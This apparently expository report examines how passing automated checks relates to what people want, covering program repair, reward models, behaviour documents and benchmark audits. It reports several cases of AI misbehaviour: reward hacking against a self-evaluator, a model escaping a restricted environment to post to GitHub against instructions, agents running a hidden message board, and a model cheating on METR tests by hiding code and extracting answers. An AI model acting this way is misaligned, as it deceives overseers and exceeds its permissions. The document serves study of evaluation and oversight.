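Qi and colleagues also judged from the developers' records that 36 of the 105 "defects" were not bugs. The developers had deliberately changed what the program should do, so the older version failed a test written for the newer one. A repair system receives the same failed test whether a programmer made a mistake or people changed what they wanted the program to do.

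The study covers only one collection of defects, which GenProg's developers assembled, and the results could be better where tests cover more of each program. Two of the researchers, Long and Rinard, had developed SPR, a rival system, but the team published its new tests, so others can check its verdicts. Qi and colleagues also cite a study of Java programs in which only 8 of 42 passing patches were undoubtedly correct. These percentages are not estimates for AI-written patches, which come from very different generators.

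### When the generator already carries intent

A weak specification does less harm if the generator rarely proposes anything unacceptable. *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, by Alur, Bodik and colleagues, describes methods that apply this idea by having the user supply a template as well as a logical specification. The template limits which programs the computer may consider, so users can express part of what they want by excluding programs.

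In Solar-Lezama's AES sketch, the specification required only that the program produce the same output as a simple version transcribed from the official standard. The simple version would have passed that check too, but it took about 20 seconds for 50,000 encryptions, while the program the loop produced took about 21 milliseconds. The programmer got this speed by writing a sketch that allowed only table lookups.

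Long and Rinard's later system, Prophet, also learns from successful human patches and tries similar ones first. Qi and colleagues report that Prophet produced correct patches for 14 of the 105 defects. SPR, which has no model of human patches, found a correct patch first for 12. Most of the improvement over GenProg, which correctly patched two, may therefore have come from a better set of candidates, and less of it from human examples.

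An AI model trained on a lot of human code probably wouldn't suggest −1 and −14 as the factors of 14, but what it has learned about people in general can still be wrong for a particular user. Lahiri considers the request to "remove duplicates" from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. Typical AI-written code keeps one copy of each number and returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. A user who wanted to drop every number that appears more than once would need [1, 3, 4].

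The objection therefore holds against any version of the argument based only on the specification, because people can satisfy the condition K_S ⊆ K_I by restricting the candidates instead of tightening the specification. But the loop doesn't test whether they have restricted the candidates enough.

Giving the loop a more powerful generator can break a guarantee that used to hold. Suppose the factoring program accepts only even numbers from 4 to 20, and the generator has only two candidates, (2, C/2) and (3, C/3). The specification A × B = C then guarantees a useful answer, because only (2, C/2) meets it. If someone adds (1, C), the guarantee is lost. Adding more candidates cannot restore it, because every unacceptable candidate that met the specification before still does. A team that improves its generator may therefore need to improve its specification too.

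### A person as the oracle

Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010) combine learning from examples with constraint solving in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*. They used this method to build short programs from components and to work out what deliberately obscured code does. Jha and Seshia explain that the method suits cases where nobody has a complete specification or where checking against one takes too long.

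In this method, the computer looks for two programs that fit all the examples so far but behave differently on some new input. The oracle gives the correct output for that input, and the computer discards the programs that disagree. TiCoder similarly shows users a test that some of its candidate programs pass and others fail.

If the oracle is the person who wants the program, people with different wishes will give different answers and may get different programs. The argument that two intents lead to the same result then fails, because the person is validating behaviour while the loop runs. In the factoring example, a person shown the possible answers for C = 14 would approve (2, 7) and reject (1, 14) and (−1, −14), which would rule out two bad programs. The person would then see (2, 2) as the answer for C = 5, reject it, and discover the question about primes.

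The person validates only the examples they see, though. A program that fits all of them may still be wrong on other inputs if the generator's range doesn't include a correct program. In Jha and Seshia's description, the method therefore ends with a check against the specification. Without a complete specification, the loop can't make that check, so someone has to try the program on further cases.

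People also get tired and make mistakes, as some participants did in the TiCoder study. A person could hardly have answered the 655 queries in the AES example, each about a 128-bit block.

### A judge trained on people's decisions

Developers can reduce the work by collecting people's verdicts on some candidates and training a model to predict their verdicts on others. The model then serves as the oracle, and it can reflect intent that nobody wrote down as a rule. If two groups of people want different things, their verdicts will differ, and so may the models trained on those verdicts and the programs that the loops return.

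Once training is over, the judge's verdicts are the loop's specification. A pass guarantees an acceptable result only if the judge rejects every unacceptable candidate the generator can propose. Even a small error rate can matter a great deal when the loop searches many candidates.

Suppose that only one candidate in 1,000 is acceptable. The judge approves every acceptable candidate but also approves 1% of the others by mistake. Out of 1,000 typical candidates, it approves the acceptable one and about 10 unacceptable ones. If the candidates arrive in random order and the loop returns the first one the judge approves, the chance that it is acceptable is about

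1 ÷ (1 + 10) ≈ 9%

The judge's verdicts are right 99% of the time, and its approval raises the chance that a candidate is acceptable from 0.1% to about 9%. The loop therefore still returns an unacceptable candidate roughly 10 times out of 11.

A loop that revises its candidates to win approval could do worse than this random search, because its revisions may lead it towards candidates that the judge wrongly approves. Developers therefore need to validate the judge on candidates the loop returns, as well as on a random sample, by comparing its verdicts with new ones from people. They also have to decide whose verdicts to collect, which measuring the judge's accuracy cannot settle.

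### When a counterexample reveals a bad specification

The loop treats every counterexample as evidence against the candidate, but a person reading the counterexample may see that the specification is at fault. In the factoring example, the checker returned C = 5 in the first run, and the loop used it to reject (2, C/2). A person might have noticed that 5 is prime and asked what the program should do with primes, two specifications before the loop ran out of candidates.

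Developers can learn a lot by reading the counterexamples as well as the final result. This works best when a specification is too strict, because a counterexample may show the loop rejecting behaviour that people would accept. A report that no solution exists can also be a sign that the specification is too strict, but the cause may instead lie in the generator. Solar-Lezama found that programmers easily leave a necessary option out of a sketch and then have trouble working out why the computer can't complete it.

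A specification that is too weak gives the reader less evidence of the problem. When the loop reached (1, C), the checker had no counterexample to return, and the person noticed the problem only by looking at the output. Someone who reviewed every counterexample but never tried the finished program could have missed it.

### When the specification is exact

Some specifications rule out every unwanted answer. Ladkin's example was the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, and AES is a practical one. People want an AES program to produce exactly the output that the official standard defines, because otherwise other software couldn't decrypt its messages. If a loop checks a candidate against a correct version of the standard on every possible input, a pass establishes that the output is what they want.

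This refutes the claim that automated correction can never deliver what people intend. But the loop doesn't show that the specification is exact. People know that from their reasons for using AES, and they also have to know that their transcription of it is correct, because the loop will reproduce any mistakes in the faster program.

A specification can also be exact about a program's output and leave out other things people care about. Solar-Lezama mentions hash tables, which use a formula to decide where to store each item. A hash table gives correct answers whatever formula it uses, but people want a formula that spreads the items evenly so that the table stays fast. He also notes that people may prefer one correct program to another because it is easier to read.

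### The claim that remains

When an automatic oracle applies a fixed specification, a pass can establish at most that the candidate meets that specification on the inputs the oracle covers. The correction loop may still produce what people want, and a pass may be evidence that it has. But to conclude that it has, somebody needs grounds other than the pass for believing that the generator can't propose an unacceptable candidate that would pass. Those grounds may be a well-understood standard, a carefully restricted generator or people's verdicts on the results.

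## Where human intent enters the training of an AI model

During training, a language model produces millions of answers, far too many for people to review one by one. Software scores the answers, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. Information about what people want has to enter through the data, the scoring or the decision to release the model. Some stages add new information, while others reuse what developers collected earlier.

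Suppose a tenant asks a chat assistant to write to a landlord who has kept the deposit. The tenant wants the money back. They presumably also want the letter to be true, though they didn't ask for that.

### Text, rules and demonstrations

In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. Software scores each prediction against the token that actually comes next. The text contains much about what people want. For example, thousands of letters to landlords show what such letters are for. But the text also contains threats, frauds and bad legal advice, and a model scores just as well for accurately continuing a dishonest letter as an honest one. Developers influence this stage mainly by choosing which text to include.

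Developers state their own intent most openly in a behaviour document, which describes how the model should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its own a constitution. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a mixture of background values and explicit rules, which the company revises as it learns from real-world use and public feedback. A rule against inventing facts would matter to the tenant, because a letter that cites a non-existent law could damage their case.

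In training from demonstrations, a person writes a good answer to a request, and the developers train the model to imitate it. The writer follows the company's instructions but has to settle many questions they leave open, such as whether the assistant should ask if the tenant damaged anything and how firm the letter should be. These decisions add new information about intent, though the writer is guessing what the tenant would want. A demonstration also shows only one good letter, so it gives little indication of which other letters would be bad.

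### Preference comparisons and the reward model

Choosing between two answers is easier than writing one, so developers show raters pairs of answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use the choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the language model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a paper on why language models sound confident, describes demonstrations, the reward model and reinforcement learning as the three stages of this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

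A common way to train a reward model assumes that if answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if A's score is higher by 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

This formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a high score doesn't mean an answer is acceptable. A rater who thinks both letters would fail may still have to pick one, and the reward model will learn to score that letter higher.

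A reward model, like any judge trained on people's decisions, is normally a fixed oracle while developers use it to train the language model. Raters don't read the new letters written during this training. If the language model starts producing a kind of letter that the raters never saw, the reward model still scores it by extrapolating from their earlier choices. The scores also stay the same if the law on deposits changes during training. To add new information, developers must collect comparisons of the newer letters and retrain the reward model.

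Reinforcement learning can also exaggerate a majority preference. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer a polite letter and 40 prefer a firm one. The reward model fits these choices best when it scores the polite letter higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, which represents the split accurately. But if training only maximises the score, the language model will always write the polite letter.

Developers usually also penalise the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Let β be the weight of this penalty, and suppose that the earlier model wrote the two kinds of letter equally often. The best balance between score and penalty is then reached when the ratio of polite letters to firm ones is

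1.5^(1/β)

With β = 1, 60% of the letters are polite, which matches the share of raters who preferred a polite letter. With β = 0.1, about 98% are polite. An engineer might choose β to keep training stable, without thinking about the 40 raters who wanted a firm letter.

### Grading by models and programs

Developers can also have another model grade answers against written rules, such as "do not state a legal deadline without a reliable source". This lets them apply a rule to far more answers than people could read. People supply the intent when they write the rule and train the grader. After that, each grade depends on how the grader interprets the rule, and the grading adds no new information about what the tenant wants.

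A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution or running unit tests on code. For the tenant's letter, a program could check that the letter states the correct deposit and fits on a page. Such checks are consistent and hard to sway with persuasive wording, but they work much better for mathematics problems than for letters because they miss most of what makes a letter good.

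*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) gives a reason to value known answers. The researchers trained a model on reasoning problems by rewarding solutions that an evaluator judged favourably. In this experiment, the model itself served as the evaluator. Accuracy improved strongly at first, then levelled off. When the researchers continued training far past that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to produce wrong solutions that made the evaluator answer "Yes". The researchers read the outputs and found the reasoning increasingly formulaic and detached from the problems.

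Giving the evaluator the correct answers to 10% of the problems prevented the collapse, and so did giving it just 1%. This is encouraging for subjects with answer keys, but it doesn't show that a few correct answers would protect a model trained to write letters. People would first have to agree on what makes a letter correct.

### Testing, release and feedback

Developers evaluate models during and after training by giving them prepared questions and grading the answers with a key, a set of rules or human graders. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes a test of how well the company's models followed the Model Spec on a set of challenging cases. Preliminary results were significantly better than those of OpenAI's best system from the previous May. The company thought most of the improvement came from better training, but acknowledged that changes to the policies might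 explain some of it. Rewriting the rules can also raise a model's adherence score. OpenAI also planned to add cases from real-world use, which would bring in situations its own staff had not thought of.

In expert testing, specialists look for faults that ordinary raters would miss. A housing lawyer could see that the letter relies on a repealed law. The lawyer judges the letter using professional knowledge, much of which nobody has written down for the model. But the lawyer doesn't know whether the tenant hopes to stay on good terms with the landlord.

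In a staged release, the company gives the model to a small group before making it widely available. These people use it for their own purposes, and staff can watch for problems. Early users may not be typical of later ones, though. If most of them are programmers, the company may learn little about how well the model helps with other tasks, such as writing a letter to a landlord.

After release, users can rate answers, complain, ask for changes or stop using the product. Their feedback affects the model only if the company collects and acts on it. Timing also matters, because the tenant will probably rate the letter straight after reading it, weeks before the landlord replies.

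| Stage | Who or what judges | Reference for the judgement | New information about intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Software | The next token in the text | Only through the choice of text |
| Behaviour document | Staff who write and approve it | Their aims, and input from others | Yes |
| Demonstrations | People who write or select them | Their idea of a good answer, within instructions | Yes |
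| Preference comparisons | Raters | Their idea of the better answer, within guidelines | Yes |
| Scoring by a reward model | The reward model | Patterns in past comparisons | No |
| Grading against written rules | Another model | The rules as the grader interprets them | No |
| Verifiable rewards | A program | A known answer or a set of tests | No, once someone has written the check |
| Evaluations | Programs, models or people | Prepared answers, rules or human judgement | When people judge answers or add new cases |
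| Expert testing | Specialists | Professional knowledge | Yes |
| Staged release | Early users and staff | Users' purposes and the company's release criteria | Yes |
| User feedback | Users | How well the answer seems to serve them | Yes, if the company uses it |

Companies repeat and combine these stages, and a model can replace a person in several of them. If a model writes the demonstrations, for example, the new information comes mainly from the people who instruct it and select its answers.

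### Why people approve of answers they don't want

Much of the new information in the table is people's approval of an answer. Approval is good evidence of some wishes. For example, the tenant is the best judge of whether a letter sounds too aggressive for them to send. Approval is weaker evidence when the person can't check the answer or hasn't yet seen its consequences.

Suppose a rater is comparing two letters that a model has written for a tenant who wants a deposit back. One quotes an invented section of a housing act. The other tells the tenant to look up the local deadline before sending it. A rater with two minutes and no legal training may well prefer the first letter because it looks finished, even though the tenant who sends it may lose the argument with the landlord.

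*The Polite Liar* argues that raters' choices teach models to sound more certain than they should. According to the paper, raters penalise answers that admit uncertainty or give little information, and they often choose a confident answer that is slightly wrong over a cautious one that is right. The reward model then scores confident answers higher, and training makes them more common. The argument is plausible, but the paper did not test it on raters. Its evidence of how raters choose comes from work by Stiennon and colleagues in 2020, long before current models.

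*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides more direct evidence by comparing a model before and after RLHF. The researchers measured how many answers received an evaluator's top rating of 5, and how often answers contained four kinds of misleading language:

- empty rhetoric
- paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression
- weasel words
- unverified claims

After training, more than 80% of answers received the top rating. The paper describes this as a 48% increase, which would put the share before training at about 54% if the increase is relative, or about 32% if it is in percentage points. On Marketplace, one of the three sets of test questions, all four kinds of misleading language also became substantially more common.

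A company that looked only at the ratings would have concluded that the training succeeded. The experiment doesn't show that the evaluators liked the answers because they were misleading. Training could also have made the answers more fluent, and the evaluators might have rated them highly for that reason. The ratings also can't show how a customer would feel after buying something because of a misleading answer. To learn that, the company would have to ask customers later.

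Flattery causes a different problem, because a flattered user may have no false belief about the task. The tenant might enjoy hearing that their first draft is excellent and rate the assistant highly, but say the next day, if asked, that they had wanted criticism. OpenAI ran into this problem in 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering.

Developers can get better evidence by giving raters time and tools to check facts, or by asking users again once they know how things turned out. Both take more effort than collecting a click. Neither can replace judgements of taste, for which the immediate reaction may be what developers need to know.

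### Searching a behaviour document for contradictions

A behaviour document can give raters and graders a steadier reference than their first impressions, but someone has to validate the document too. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for places where such documents contradict themselves or leave the right behaviour unclear.

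The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and sampled 150,000 pairs. AI models then wrote requests in which the two values in a pair conflicted. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will "definitely" halve IT costs, with no caveats. The models also wrote versions in which the user already favoured one value. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios.

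Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the scenarios. Each answer was then scored on each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposed the value) to 6 (strongly favoured it). The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores on each value and used the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement. For example, scores of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 from five models have a standard deviation of about 1.96. A disagreement of 1.5 or more counted as high, which guarantees that at least two models differed by 3 points or more on one of the values.

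The hypothesis is that models trained on an unclear document will resolve the unclear parts differently. To test it, Zhang and colleagues asked three AI models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. An answer failed if a majority of the judges considered it either non-compliant or ambiguous. The table shows the results for samples of 1,000 scenarios.

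| Scenarios | All five models passed | At least one failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When five quite different answers all fail, the document may allow no good answer. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which helping the user risked breaking a safety rule, while refusing broke the principle "assume best intentions". All five models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least.

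The method also revealed a document that was too permissive. A user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence. Every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed all the answers, and the document gave no basis for distinguishing them, even though some would have been much more useful to someone who needed help.

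A shared failure doesn't always mean that the document is at fault. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues point out that, under the Model Spec, models should present perspectives from across the range of opinion and, in a similar example, should write a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI could retrain the models to write the essay or change the document to permit the refusal. The text can't settle that choice, which depends on what OpenAI and the people it serves want.

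The judges are the weakest part of the study. Each pair agreed on only about 68% to 77% of 5,000 answers. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 when judges always agree, was 0.42. If a single judge's objection had been enough to fail an answer, all five models would have failed in 49.4% of the highest-disagreement scenarios instead of 9.7%. The study therefore gives good evidence that disagreement helps locate problems in the document, but a poor estimate of their extent.

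Zhang and colleagues also use the judges' disagreements. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. One judge passed the answer because everything in it was accurate, but another failed it because leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate as a whole. The people who maintain the document can read such a case and decide whether their rule on accuracy covers omissions.

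### Comparing a behaviour document with public opinion

Zhang and colleagues' method wouldn't reveal a clear, consistent rule that the public dislikes, because models could all follow it without difficulty. Finding such rules requires asking people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports an attempt to do so with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States.

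Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking, and scored and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to represent different opinions and taken the fourth from GPT-4o. Because participants judged examples and didn't read the Model Spec, they could react to behaviour without interpreting a long document. TiCoder similarly shows programmers a test instead of a formula.

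OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, which ranked the same answers according to the document. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

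The 80% figure doesn't measure the effect of the document alone. OpenAI notes that the ranker had earlier been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it read the rules. It might have agreed with participants fairly often without the Model Spec, and researchers could test this by having it rank the answers again without the document. If the figure counts pairs of answers, random rankings would agree about 50% of the time. An average can also hide a group of people who disagree with the document far more often than the rest.

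OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into changes. In the automated version, a reasoning model proposed new wording, and the ranker tested whether it brought the document's rankings closer to the participants'. This is a correction loop whose specification is a fixed set of rankings. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher picked up from one conversation that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated version missed this.

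Staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, practical limits and risks that the examples could not show, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI used the public's views as evidence but made the final decisions itself, adopting some changes, deferring others and rejecting others. It was less likely to adopt changes to the rules at the top of the document's hierarchy.

The exercise has other limits, most of which OpenAI acknowledges. The company chose the prompts, and participants had to be able to read English. They judged each example in isolation, so someone could approve of more erotic content without considering how to protect children. OpenAI validated the existing document against people's preferences, but it didn't show participants the final proposals, so it did not validate its own revision in the same way.

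### Mapping what nobody has tested

Yoav Hollander, who used the delivery robot as an example of a spec bug, proposes keeping track of which parts of a behaviour document developers have never tested. In Foretellix's *V&V takes on “Pacing the frontier”* (2026), he adapts a method that engineers use for computer chips and self-driving cars. Developers would draw up a map of combinations, each consisting of

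- a configuration of the model, such as a public chatbot or an agent in a training environment
- a clause of the document
- a situation

They would record whether anyone had tested each combination and whether the model passed. They would treat an untested combination as a known risk when deciding whether to release the model.

Hollander illustrates the idea with an incident at OpenAI. Under the Model Spec, instructions from the people a model works for take priority over instructions in the material it is working on. Someone told a model to post its results only to the messaging service Slack. The task included an instruction to post them to the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model did so after finding a weakness in the restricted environment it was running in. Based on public information, Hollander thinks OpenAI had marked this kind of conflict for testing but never tested it, though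 he says he could be wrong. A coverage map would have shown the gap before the incident.

As with spec bugs, Hollander wants developers who find one failure to look for others like it and add those situations to the map. In another OpenAI incident, agents ran a hidden message board for months. No check failed, because nobody had written one that could detect the board. Hollander suggests that developers respond by adding the ways agents can communicate as a new dimension of the map.

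Such a map grows quickly. With 5 configurations, 40 clauses and 100 situations, it would have 20,000 combinations, and testing each 50 times would take a million runs. Even if a model passed all 50 runs for one combination, its failure rate there could still be as high as about 6% under the 3/n rule. Developers would have to choose which combinations to test most, and their choice would reflect which failures they feared.

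Hollander calls his proposal "reasoning by analogy" and reports no trial of it on a language model. The analogy is reasonable for finding gaps, because people can forget to test a clause as they can forget to test a car in fog. It is weaker if a model behaves well only when being tested. Hollander considers that problem extremely hard and closer to computer security. He intends the map mainly for models that already behave well in most situations.

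A full map would also not show whether each clause is worth following. Hollander separately recommends searching the document, together with the instructions that companies and users add to it, for contradictions and unsafe rules. He would keep the system that checks a model as independent of it as possible, for example by using a judge from a different model family, because related models may make the same mistakes.

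### Whether evaluating a model is verification or validation

Before companies wrote behaviour documents, developers often had little to check a model against except examples. Researchers disagree about what to call that check.

In the textbook *Machine Learning in Production*, Kästner (2025) argues that evaluating a model is validation. Developers use machine learning because they can't write down the rules for a task such as recognising cancer in a scan. They have a general aim and some labelled examples, which Kästner accepts as partial or implicit specifications, but nothing that determines the right output for every possible scan. They also expect some mistakes, so one wrong answer is no reason to reject a cancer model, though it would be a bug in a tax program.

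Kästner asks whether a model fits a purpose, which can't be judged by accuracy alone. If one patient in 2,000 has cancer, a model that always reports "no cancer" is right for 1,999 of them but useless for screening. The number of false alarms a hospital should accept to avoid missing a case depends on how each kind of mistake affects patients.

Kästner compares machine learning to requirements engineering. A requirements engineer interviews people and works out a specification that fits their needs, while a learning algorithm works out rules that fit the data. On this view, the trained model is a kind of specification, and turning it into running software is the easy part. He sees one important difference: people can read a written specification but usually can't tell from a model's parameters what rules it follows. In *Model Correctness and Accuracy*, slides from his course, he calls the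 comparison his "pet theory" and warns that it will probably confuse people without a longer explanation.

Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, treat evaluation as verification. They worked for DENSO, a car-parts maker that has to agree with its customers on what a component must do. They propose treating the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as part of the design specification. Engineers would then verify a model by running it on the test data and separately checking properties that this can't measure, such as resistance to tiny changes in an image.

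Developers often collect one pool of data and set part of it aside for testing, so if the pool contains no rainy nights, neither does the test. Kuwajima and colleagues propose specifying the test conditions first. In their example, 40% of the test data comes from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. Each condition has its own targets, such as recognising 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles on fine days. Separate targets would expose a model that was wrong every time on rainy nights but perfect in the other conditions, which would still score 90% overall.

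The two views overlap more than their labels suggest. Kästner also recommends measuring accuracy separately for important groups of cases and treats tests of particular behaviours as partial specifications. Kuwajima and colleagues also want test data to match the conditions of use and warn that those conditions may change after release.

The choice matters most when a model passes its tests. If the test data are the requirements, a supplier whose model meets the targets has done what it agreed to. If the car then fails in snow, the fault is in the requirements, and whoever approved the test data should have noticed that snow was missing. This makes responsibility clear, but it may encourage a team to stop at the agreed score. In Kästner's view, a good score doesn't show whether the model is useful, so the team has to keep looking at how people use it. The risk with this view is that a team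 will call any test on held-out data "validation" and assume that it has consulted its users.

Kuwajima and colleagues more accurately describe how a test runs, because software compares the model's outputs with labels that somebody set in advance. But Kästner better describes the question the test is meant to help answer. A test score helps answer that question only if the test cases resemble real use and the labels match what people would accept.

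OpenAI's adherence tests verify a language model by comparing its answers with the Model Spec. Asking the public to rank answers validates the Spec, and tenants who use the model to recover their deposits can validate the model. Kästner's idea of a learned specification especially suits the reward model, because developers derive it from people's judgements and then check millions of answers against it.

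Unless companies decide who does this work, each team may leave it to another. Wu (2024), in *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software*, interviewed 11 software developers, machine-learning scientists and technical leaders from nine companies. Some reported that nobody was clearly responsible for testing the whole system. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a paper for a requirements engineering conference, argues that developers still need a systematic process for connecting stakeholders' needs to the constraints of machine learning.

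## Judging whether an AI system that passes its checks is what was wanted

Suppose a software company makes one manager responsible for deciding whether to let an AI model fix bugs in its product. The model has passed 60% of a set of test tasks. In each task, it reads a description of a bug and writes a patch. Software then checks the patch with tests the model hasn't seen. The manager still needs to know how often the company would want to use the model's patches.

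The manager can find out in five steps:

1. Name what each score compares the model's work with.
2. Ask independent experts to read a random sample of the patches that passed and another of those that failed.
3. Use the experts' verdicts to estimate how often the tests give false passes and false fails.
4. Decide, before any results come in, which human objections can block the release.
5. Where the experts and the tests disagree, correct the specification as well as the model.

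### What each score compares

The same test runs can produce very different scores, depending on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

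| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Its standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which suits a manager who wants bugs fixed by permitted means. Counting cheating as success measures only whether the output satisfied the checker, since a model that extracts an answer has not shown that it could have done the work. Excluding cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

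METR also believes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The manager should therefore ask for the instructions and the rule on cheating along with the score.

### From a pass rate to acceptable work

Suppose the experts read 50 of the passing patches and reject 25. The best estimate is then that half of the passing patches are acceptable, so the share of all tasks with an acceptable passing patch is

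60% × 50% = 30%

An estimate from a sample of 50 is imprecise. The standard error of the acceptance rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50), or about 7 percentage points, so the 95% range extends about 14 points in each direction, from 36% to 64% of the passing patches. Multiplying by the 60% pass rate gives roughly 22% to 38% of all tasks. If the experts read 200 patches and still rejected half, that last range would narrow to about 26% to 34%.

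The 30% leaves out good patches that failed the tests. Suppose the experts also read 50 of the failures and accept 5. Failures make up 40% of the tasks, so this adds 40% × 10% = 4%. The total is 34%, with a 95% range of about 25% to 43%. For 1,000 tasks, the best estimates are:

| | Experts would accept | Experts would reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Failed the tests | 40 | 360 | 400 |
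| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

Such a table gives very different error rates. Half of the passes are false, while the tests let through 45% of the unacceptable patches (300 of 660). To interpret this model's score, the manager needs the share of passes that are false. That share may not hold for another model, because a model that writes more good patches will have a smaller share of false passes even if the tests stay the same.

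Even if the experts had accepted none of the 50 failures, up to about 6% of all failures, or 2.4% of all tasks, could still be acceptable under the 3/n bound.

The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that the experts judge fairly. Ten patches for the same bug provide less information than ten patches for different bugs. The experts also shouldn't know whether a patch passed or who wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed code reviewers on how willing they would be to accept, without asking for further explanation, changes that had passed automatic tests. For changes that tidy code without altering what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI-written version lower than the human-written one, and 21 rated it higher. The question about the AI version always came second and was worded slightly differently, so these figures may overstate the prejudice against AI.

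Experts also need to be free to report what they find. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says it didn't change any conclusions because of this review, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Tests that reject correct patches

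OpenAI's audits of two widely used collections of programming tasks give the manager good reason to check whether a failed test means that the patch was bad.

The tasks in both collections come from real software projects. In each one, somebody reported a problem, a programmer fixed it, and the project's maintainers accepted the fix along with tests. A model receives the report and the old code, and software runs the tests on the model's patch. But the programmer wrote the tests to check that fix, and other fixes may work just as well.

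OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove tasks with this fault. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second look at 138 of them, which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. It divided the faults into three groups:

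- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests insisted on details of the original fix. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so a working patch that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra behaviour. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but the description mentioned only one of them.
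- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

These percentages do not apply to the whole collection, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a model often failed. The 59.4% corresponds to 82 problems, so if the 362 problems outside the audit were all sound, about 16% of the collection would be faulty.

A flawed test can also make a pass suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI, its developer, considered almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a version of the software released around that time had introduced such a parameter. It had probably learned this from its training data, and that kind of knowledge would not help it with a company's private code. The manager's experts should therefore look closely at passes that seem too good.

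OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another collection of coding tasks, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher then judged 200 of them to be broken. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken.

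In some of the broken tasks, the tests had the opposite fault of checking too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. Overly strict tests may have been easier for the agents to detect than missing ones.

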